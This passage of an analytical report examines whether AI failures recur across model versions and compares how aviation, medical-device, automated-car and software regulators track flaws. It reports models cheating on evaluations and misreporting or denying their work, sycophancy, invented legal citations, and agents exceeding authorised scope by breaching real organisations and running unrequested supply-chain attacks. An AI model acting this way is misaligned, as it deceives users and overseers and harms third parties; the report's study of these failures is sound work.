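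### Invented citations in court filings

In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

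Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI system made up. It also includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Six weeks before *Mata*, the best-known case, an Australian court dismissed an appeal that cited fictitious authorities. The court suggested that the appellant might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

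Charlotin's list had 1,455 decisions in mid-May 2026. By 23 November it had grown to 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin's totals for the first three quarters of 2026 were 462, 435 and 376, and he had found 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November. Later discoveries will raise the recent figures somewhat. His list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those must date from before October. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

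Matthew Lee, an English barrister, once expected better technology to solve the problem of AI hallucinations and fake citations. In February 2025 he knew of only two or three British cases. By late October 2026 he had collected 100 entries, some confirmed and others suspected or disputed. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) acknowledges that his prediction was wrong.

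These lists show that the harm keeps happening, but they seldom show which models cause it. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill examined, 321 gave the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Only 117, or 20%, named a tool. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 named Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Vaquill describes no column for the model version, and even the entry for *Mata* gives the tool only as "ChatGPT". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published an analysis of 114 American cases from a year earlier, and most of those did not specify the tool either.

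In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They based the requests on real filings in which courts had found invented citations. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases and counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name.

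GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o versions of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and chance is unlikely to explain the rise (*p* = 0.001). Comparing only GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.1 would have shown a decline and missed the failure's return after GPT-4o.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, and a single false one can be enough for a fine. If a model invents a share *h* of its citations, and its errors are independent, the chance that a document with *c* citations contains at least one invented case is

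1 − (1 − *h*)^*c*.

For a document with ten citations, that chance is 94% at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at GPT-4o's and 49% at GPT-5.1's. With twenty citations, it rises to 74% for GPT-5.1. The later models also tend to cite less famous cases, so a reader is less likely to notice an error. Other courts had typically cited GPT-3.5's choices more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o's.

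The number of American court decisions involving lawyers rose about fiftyfold between 2023 and 2025, even though GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both invented a much smaller share of citations than GPT-3.5 had. Changes in the models therefore cannot explain the growth, which more likely came from wider use, perhaps together with more alert judges.

Charlotin could still be right about the recent decline. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and the models that followed may invent fewer citations. But lawyers may have become more careful after three years of fines, or judges may no longer write about every case. The court records rarely identify the model, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

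Invented cases are also the easiest kind of false citation to catch. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list in October involved a real authority cited for a point it did not support. Demir tested a related weakness by giving models 5,314 passages from court opinions and having them choose which of several summaries described the case each passage cited. For 1,670 of the passages, none of the summaries was right, and the models had the option of rejecting them all.

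GPT-4o mini, from 2024, chose a wrong summary in 85.6% of those 1,670 cases. Among newer models, GLM 5.3 Flash did so in about 62% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 37.8%. This suggests progress, but the three models come from different developers, so the results are not evidence that any one model family has improved.

### Sycophancy after the GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even if that means endorsing a false belief or a bad plan. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

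In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the usual tests and a small user trial looked good, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

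*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already found sycophancy in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta before the GPT-4o update. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The update was therefore a severe recurrence of a known failure, which makes the lack of a release test for sycophancy harder to excuse.

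OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that the rate of sycophancy on prompts designed to elicit it was 14.5% for GPT-4o and 5.2% for the main GPT-5 model. It also reports that in early use by customers, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, but sycophancy fell in both the targeted test and real use, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 had merely learned to pass the test.

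Results from longer conversations were less reassuring. In delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 still did badly in August 2025 and improved only in October. Sycophancy seems to have declined between GPT-4o and late 2025, but faster in some kinds of conversation than in others.

Sheahan also found that GPT-5's problems were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve conversational tone, which matched criticism that GPT-5 was less warm. Developers who train a model to flatter less may have to check that it hasn't become too cold, and a register that recorded only sycophancy would omit this fault.

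### Cheating on tasks and false claims about the work

A model cheats when it earns a good score without doing what the task was meant to require. It may also claim to have finished work it never did. Both failures mislead the person relying on the result, and the false claim often hides the cheating.

One false claim of this kind became much less common between o3 and GPT-5. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI describes removing the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and then asking models the questions. o3 answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time instead of pointing out that they were missing. GPT-5 did this 9% of the time.

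OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this, so the test with missing images was close to what the model had practised. The rate of deception fell by about 90% on that test. In conversations typical of ordinary use, OpenAI found a smaller drop of 56%, from 4.8% of o3's responses to 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. The missing-image result alone would therefore greatly overstate how far false claims in general had declined.

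In real conversations, this failure also takes forms that no chart question would detect. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited several hours and kept asking for the result before the model contradicted its earlier progress reports. Sheahan found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and better honesty in GPT-5.1 than in GPT-5, but gave no rates. Later models did not improve steadily, since "lying about tools" became about three times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

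Cheating also continued into 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July that every model it had examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports attempts in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

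Cheating therefore persists, but these figures don't show whether it is becoming more or less common. METR and AISI used different tasks, and AISI counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action a model took to achieve its goal. Comparing o3's 30% with Sol's 12.6% would mainly compare the tests. To measure a trend, someone would have to run AISI's tasks on the older model with the same tools and time limit.

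### Agents acting outside their authorised scope

AISI's definition of cheating overlaps with a more dangerous failure, in which an agent acts on systems without its operator's authorisation. Several incidents of this kind became public in 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. If so, investigators could reasonably classify the incident as either cheating or unauthorised access, and their choice would affect how often each type of failure appears to recur.

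Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had configured those evaluations incorrectly.

OpenAI has described an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during tests by AISI. AISI had authorised the model to attack only a simulated network. The testers had given it live internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers to measure its full ability. They had not explicitly told it how it could and could not use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

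These incidents involved several named models from two developers, so the pattern is not confined to one version. But the way people set up the tests was part of the cause, and changing the model would not have corrected Anthropic's configuration or clarified AISI's instructions. The incidents also don't establish that the tendency is new. Earlier models may have been just as prone to exceed their instructions but lacked the internet access or skill to do much damage.

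Comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, should be more informative, but their results conflict. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's safety overview also reports fewer potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes figures from OpenAI's announcement in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

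AISI got a very different result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment with the cybersecurity classifiers off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Socket criticised OpenAI's announcement for leaving out independent findings of this kind, which appear in Astra's system card.

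Both results could be correct. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and succeed. If it attempts one in a share *a* of runs and succeeds in a share *s* of those attempts, the rate of completed attacks is

*a* × *s*.

If, hypothetically, both models attempted an attack in 32% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 90%, Sol would complete attacks in 6.4% of runs and Astra in 28.8%. These rates are very close to AISI's figures, although in this example Astra is no more inclined to attack than Sol. Astra could even have made fewer attempts than Sol and still completed more attacks. Counting attempts and successes separately would help establish whether Astra was more willing to attack or only more capable.

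A more capable model can do more harm even if its judgement has not got worse, so the distinction between capability and judgement matters little to someone whose systems are attacked. But developers would need different remedies for the two. Training a model to respect its limits is meant to prevent attempts to exceed them, while isolating it from real networks limits the damage when that training fails.

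The settings also differ. Ordinary programming tasks rarely give an agent a reason to attack anyone, so a model could do well on thousands of them and still behave badly in a demanding hacking test. AISI ran its test with safeguards switched off, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often customers would see such an attack. Because the two tests used different scenarios and safeguards, they do not show whether Astra behaves better or worse than Sol overall.

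### Why some failures persist

The best-supported explanation is that training often rewards the failure. Demir cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that models keep making things up because training and evaluation reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Guessing is then always at least as good as admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the average becomes

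*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of four points, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

Demir's work provides some experimental support. The developer of the model Jev trained it to give an accurate probability for each possible answer, instead of training it to please human raters. When no summary was correct, Jev still chose one in 30.1% of cases, the lowest rate of any model compared. Demir then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to match Jev's probabilities, and it learned to answer and abstain much as Jev did. Since this was the same model before and after training, the change is good evidence that the training signal affects how readily a model guesses.

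Asking for probabilities instead of text does not fully solve the problem. Jev also declined to choose in 26.2% of cases that did have a correct summary, while every ordinary language model did so in fewer than 8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, another model of Jev's type, still chose a wrong summary in 60.8% of cases that had no correct one.

The GPT-4o update also suggests that training rewards can cause failures. OpenAI added a reward for user approval, sycophancy rose, and withdrawing the update reversed the rise. But the update contained other changes too, so the effect of the reward cannot be isolated. Training gives models an obvious incentive to cheat when it rewards a high score without a way to check how the model obtained it, though the 2026 incidents do not establish that such rewards were the cause.

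Similar training methods might also explain why models from different companies fail in the same ways. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, and AISI found cheating in every model it examined, so one company's mistake is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But developers tend to use similar training methods and rewards, so these findings don't separate the effects of the two. To do that, researchers would need to give the same tasks to models trained in substantially different ways.

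Product design has some effect, at least on citations. Demir cites evaluations in which legal research tools that look up real documents still gave false information in 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models did so in at least 58%. The figures come from separate studies, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

False citations keep reaching courts partly because people file them without checking, and their reasons for not checking do not change when a company releases a new model. In October 2026, an American federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted to taking legal propositions from an AI tool without confirming them. People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries on Charlotin's list, and Liu and colleagues point out that such people often cannot afford the databases needed to check a citation. Lawyers with access to those databases have told courts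 that they lacked the time.

In the repeated test, however, the researchers gave every model the same requests and checked all the answers themselves, so user habits cannot explain GPT-5.1's higher rate. Neither incidents nor tests can yet separate the effects of training, skill and permissions on whether agents exceed their scope.

| Pattern | Versions compared | Direction of change | Strength of evidence |
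|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal citations, repeated test | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (mid-2024) and GPT-5.1 | Returning: about 25%, then 1.23%, then 6.57% | Strong for these models, since all received the same 92 requests |
| AI-generated errors in court filings | Courts rarely identify the model | Cases rose steeply in 2025 and seem to have fallen during 2026 | Strong that the harm continues, weak on which models cause it |
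| Sycophancy | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fading: 14.5% to 5.2% on OpenAI's test | Moderate. Real use also improved, but long conversations initially did not |
| Confident answers about missing images | o3 and GPT-5 | Fading: 86.7% to 9% | Strong for this narrow test, weaker for false claims in general |
| Cheating on tasks | o3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview | Persistent, with no reliable trend | Strong that it continues, but the tests differ |
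| Acting outside authorised scope | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Disputed: 48% to 0% in OpenAI's test, 6.3% to 29.2% in AISI's | Strong that it occurs in several models, weak on whether the tendency is growing |

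## How other industries track failures in products that change

Makers of aircraft, medical devices, cars and ordinary software also have to decide whether a failure in one version of a product matters for the next. Some regulators review changes before they go into service, and some let companies rely on a predecessor's record for a new product. Others ask companies to record which version was involved in each event. Software engineers give each flaw a permanent number and list the versions that have it.

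### Aircraft types also change

Aircraft types change a good deal over their decades in service. The FAA approves each type by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer can later apply to amend the certificate to cover a changed design, called a derivative model. Boeing received the certificate for the 737 in 1967 and has since had it amended to cover longer bodies, new wings, new engines and electronic displays.

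The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to redo almost the whole investigation. Smaller changes fall under the FAA's changed product rule, which normally requires the altered aircraft to meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies to make the change, not those of the original approval. Older standards can still apply if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the newest standard would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

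This is in effect a legal test of whether evidence from before a change still applies. The evidence remains valid for whatever the change leaves alone, so the test depends on someone correctly identifying what the change affects.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a derivative of the earlier 737. Its engines were larger and sat higher and further forward than its predecessor's, which made the nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

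On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down.

The previous generation of 737s, which did not have MCAS, had flown for almost two decades with a very good safety record. A faulty angle sensor on those aircraft could set off false warnings but could not make software move the stabiliser repeatedly. Their record could therefore show how often such sensors failed, but not what a failure would do in the MAX.

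Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development by extending it to lower speeds and increasing the largest single movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A panel of international regulators later found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it gave the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted movement. But the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the sensor failure, which sets off several other alarms at the same time.

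The Lion Air crash also followed a near miss. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, and landed safely. Their written report mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but left out the continuous stall warning and their use of the switches. Indonesian investigators concluded that, as a result, neither the mechanics nor the next crew had this information.

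Within nine days of the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to warn pilots that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, and to refer them to an existing emergency procedure. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a redesign there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The FAA still let airlines fly the MAX while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

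The changes in the 737 MAX made its predecessor's record misleading, but they did not prevent investigators from learning from a crash. Flight recorders let investigators identify the new software's role after one crash, whereas finding the rudder fault in the older 737 took eight years. The delay in 2018 came from the decision about how to act on that finding.

### The early years of a new type

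The MAX had its two fatal crashes within two years of entering service. Some older types also crashed several times in their first few years. Airlines began flying the Boeing 727 in 1964, and four crashed in the six months from August 1965. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 and had three fatal crashes by January 1992. The Boeing 787, however, began carrying passengers in 2011 and had no fatal accident until June 2025.

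These are selected cases, and they give counts rather than rates, so they do not establish that aircraft types are generally more dangerous in their early years than later. Early crashes also do not always mean that the design is faulty. In one of the 727 crashes, at Salt Lake City, the captain let the aircraft descend too fast. Pilots may need time to learn how a new type behaves.

Early rates are also hard to measure because a new aircraft type has made few flights. Suppose a mature type has about one fatal crash in ten million flights. By the Poisson formula, a new type with the same underlying rate would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of two or more fatal crashes in its first 500,000 flights, so two early crashes would be strong evidence of a problem. But 500,000 crash-free flights would be weak evidence that the new type is as safe as the mature one, because by the rule of three they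 would rule out only rates above about six per million, which is 60 times the mature type's rate.

### Medical devices that inherit approval

Most medical devices in the US reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may have relied on an older predicate, so a new device can be several steps removed from the last one that anyone studied closely.

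A manufacturer may even use a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the FDA's category for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined 156 devices that had been cleared through 510(k) and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

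The team then compared the recalled devices with similar ones that had no such recall. Devices that relied on a recalled predicate had a 6.4 times higher risk of a Class I recall. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for later products, and 50 of these had at least one descendant with a Class I recall, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*.

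The researchers chose devices that had already failed, so the 44.1% does not show how common recalled predicates are among devices in general. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* opens by wrongly presenting the figure as a share of all devices the FDA authorised through 510(k).

The study also cannot show that faults passed from one device to the next. For example, an infusion pump might have a software error, while its predecessor had a bad battery. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and comparing similar products only partly corrects for this. People may also inspect a device more closely if its predecessor was recalled.

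A larger study found a weaker association. *Association between regulatory submission characteristics* used software to extract the predicates cited for 35,176 devices. Of these devices, 4,007 (11.4%) had a Class I recall or a Class II recall (for less serious hazards) by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to have a recall than devices that cited none, according to the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*. Devices with newer predicates also had more recalls. One possible reason is that faults in newer predicates have had less time to appear, though newer products may differ in other ways.

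Together, the studies suggest that a predecessor's bad record is a useful warning about a newer product, even when nobody has shown that the two share a fault. To use that warning, people need to know which predecessor the product came from, and the FDA's 510(k) files identify it.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Repeating the 510(k) process for every software update would be slow, particularly for devices that use AI. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes before the maker carries them out. For AI devices, the FDA recommends that the plan contain three parts:

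1. a description of the planned modifications
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from a new scanner if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The maker can release an update that meets this condition without a new submission to the FDA, but needs a new submission if it wants the program to look for tumours as well.

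If another manufacturer wants to use such a device as a predicate, the law also requires it to compare its product with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan. Otherwise a new device could rely on a version that the FDA had never examined.

A plan can miss failures that its tests barely cover. The program could meet its 95% target and still get worse at detecting a rare kind of stroke that appears in few of the test scans. The approach also works better for products with a narrow purpose. The maker of a stroke detector can specify most of what the detector must continue to do, but this would be much harder for the maker of a general chatbot.

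### Crash reports for automated cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required named companies to report crashes involving automated cars. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover systems that drive by themselves and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully attentive. A company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

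Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving systems, they also have five days to report a crash in which a vehicle is towed away, and until the middle of the following month to report many less serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) justifies monthly rather than quarterly reports partly by how quickly these systems change, including through over-the-air updates.

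According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a change in 2023 replaced the reporting form's single version field with three, for the whole system, its hardware and its software. The 2025 order shortened the form, and its text mentions only an "automation feature version", described as a trade name or other designator. If a company enters just a trade name, the entry works like an alias for an AI model, and crashes under two software releases can look like crashes of the same system.

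Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep this field confidential, along with the crash narrative and whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for. NHTSA still sees the answers, but the public file redacts them until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request. The files mark each redaction, but *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's guide to the data, doesn't give a total. When *The Washington Post* sued for withheld crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked, a comparison that independent safety researchers would also want to make.

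Several organisations objected to the secrecy or asked for more data when NHTSA sought to renew its authority to collect the reports. The agency replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that federal law limits what it can release and that it would keep the order unchanged for now. It is planning a regulation to make the order permanent.

Even the data NHTSA receives has gaps. Companies must send an update if they learn something materially new about any of nine fields. The version is not one of those fields, though the agency asks companies to contact it about errors. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA declined to add mileage, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and was not designed for comparing companies. A maker whose cars automatically transmit crash data may also report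 more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

The order works better as a starting point for investigations. Each report identifies the individual car, so NHTSA can ask the company what software that car was running. The agency can also demand mileage at that stage, and outsiders can do neither.

Recalls can show which software versions had a fault, information that public crash reports lack. In May 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled software released before 7 November 2024 in 1,212 vehicles because cars running it could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had already installed a fix throughout the fleet by the end of December 2024, but the recall created a public record linking a particular failure to particular releases. Investigators can use that record to check whether a later crash is a regression.

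### Numbering software flaws

Software engineers record more precisely which versions have a fault. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999, is an international catalogue of security flaws. An authorised organisation, often the software's maker, gives each flaw a permanent number and publishes a record of the versions it affects.

CVE-2021-44228 is the record for a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to log events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log specially written text. The record lists the affected versions as 2.0-beta9 to 2.15.0, except for the security releases 2.3.1, 2.12.2 and 2.12.3. It also records that version 2.15.0 switched the dangerous feature off by default and that 2.16.0 removed it.

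The Log4j flaw remained in successive versions for about eight years before anyone published it. Once a public record listed the affected versions, administrators could check whether theirs was among them without waiting for an attack. Engineers soon found that the fix in version 2.15.0 was incomplete in some configurations. They gave that problem its own number, CVE-2021-45046, so people who had already updated could tell that they needed to update again.

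The CVE system depends on software releases having fixed contents and names that can be put in order, so it is less useful for online services. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw that could let an attacker extract information from its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had no version to look up or update. Researchers can still use the CVE number to refer to the flaw, but not to work out which past conversations were at risk.

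Many AI failures are also matters of degree, whereas version 2.16.0 of Log4j no longer contains the dangerous feature. A language model that used to invent one citation in four may now invent one in fifteen. Calling it "affected" or "fixed" would be misleading without the rate and the test used to measure it.

### What AI providers would have to supply

| Approach | What it depends on | What AI providers do now |
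|---|---|---|
| Review the change (aircraft, advance plans for devices) | A full description of the change, tests of what it affects, and someone with the power to refuse it | Publish tests for major releases but few for smaller updates. In the US and EU, no regulator has to approve a new general-purpose model first |
| Inherit evidence (510(k)) | A named predecessor and its record of failures | Often name the previous product, but seldom explain which weights, data or training the new model shares with it |
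| Log the version with each event (automated cars) | An exact version at the time of the event, and a duty to report it | Give dated identifiers to developers, but not to people using a chatbot |
| Number the flaw (CVE) | Fixed releases, and a test for whether each one has the flaw | Keep some snapshots fixed, but rarely list which ones share a behavioural failure |

These approaches work best together. Reviewing a change can prevent a failure, but the FAA's review of the MAX shows that this depends heavily on reviewers knowing what the change does. Inherited evidence can direct attention to a product based on an earlier one that had problems. Event reports can reveal hazards that both methods missed, and a numbered record lets people find the other versions at risk.

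It is also hard for one reporting system to serve every purpose. Wei and Heim compared nine US industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) and found that systems seldom combine learning with holding companies accountable, because people report less freely if they expect a penalty. NASA's scheme for pilots protects those who report, whereas NHTSA can seek fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day from companies that fail to report. People who report voluntarily may be more candid about what went wrong, but a regulator can more easily require companies to report the exact software version.

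Failure rates are easier to estimate in aviation than in AI, because authorities record flights and can sometimes work out how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. AI providers rarely publish how many conversations each model snapshot handles, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the share of AI failures that get reported.

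## How reports could be keyed to model versions

To tell whether a failure occurs in one AI model or several, we need to know which version each incident report describes. A *version key* is the set of fields in a report that identifies the deployed system involved. For a chatbot, the key has to include the model snapshot, prompt, filters, tools and host. Most registers and reporting laws collect much less.

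### What registers and laws record now

Public registers mostly identify systems by name. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, as they stood in May 2024. The two had only six fields in common: an incident number, a title, a description, a date, and the names of the system's developer and deployer (the organisation that put it to use). AIAAIC also recorded the system's name and release year, but neither register had a field for the version.

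Editors of the AI Incident Database now also record the "implicated systems" in each incident, which their guide defines broadly as the named products, models, platforms or workflows involved. An editor could enter a dated model snapshot, but "ChatGPT" would also fit the definition. One AIAAIC entry from 2024 is headlined "ChatGPT 'goes crazy', speaks gibberish". In that case, the product's name and release year would not help an investigator decide whether the cause was a new model or a server fault.

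Companies that report under a law usually know more than editors do, but the law may not require them to share what they know. In the EU's AI Act, Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) left general-purpose models out of its draft guidance on Article 73 and has published a separate reporting template for each kind of product.

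The Commission released a draft of the high-risk template for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the template's fields for identifying a product: a number in the EU database, a serial or batch number, and the software and firmware versions. (The paper's reference list attributes these fields to the general-purpose template, which is probably a mistake because the EU database is for high-risk systems.) Such fields suit a medical scanner better than a product built on another company's language model. The maker of a recruitment tool could correctly report its own software version without mentioning that the model inside had changed the day before.

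The general-purpose template followed on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Its fields match the EU's Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the code's third draft, which committed providers to report the chain of events behind an incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and to analyse the root cause. A provider could hardly do this without knowing which snapshot was running, but the quoted wording does not require the provider to name it. Providers have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, and must record any information that is still missing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act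 legal.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, but neither the definition nor the deadlines mention model versions. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

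The OECD has proposed 29 criteria for a common reporting framework. In the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, these mainly cover how people were using the system, how autonomously it worked and whether other systems were involved. The comparison lists version numbers only for the Commission's form.

| Register or law | What identifies the system | Does it call for a version? | Who supplies the information |
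|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Developer, deployer and "implicated systems" | No separate field in the 2024 comparison | Anyone may submit a report, and editors review it |
| AIAAIC | Developer, deployer, system name and release year | No field in the 2024 comparison | Anyone may submit a report, and editors review it |
| OECD's 29 criteria | Use, autonomy and other systems involved | Sidhu and colleagues mention none | Depends on who adopts the criteria |
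| Commission's high-risk template (draft) | EU database number, serial or batch number | Yes, for software and firmware | The provider |
| Commission's general-purpose template | Chain of events and root cause | Not in the quoted draft of the code | The provider |
| California's SB 53 | "A frontier model" | Not in the definition or deadlines | The developer |

Organisations that know which model version was involved in an incident report mainly under laws limited to severe incidents, while the registers that accept a wider range of incidents rely on people who usually cannot find out the version.

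### Proposals for better records

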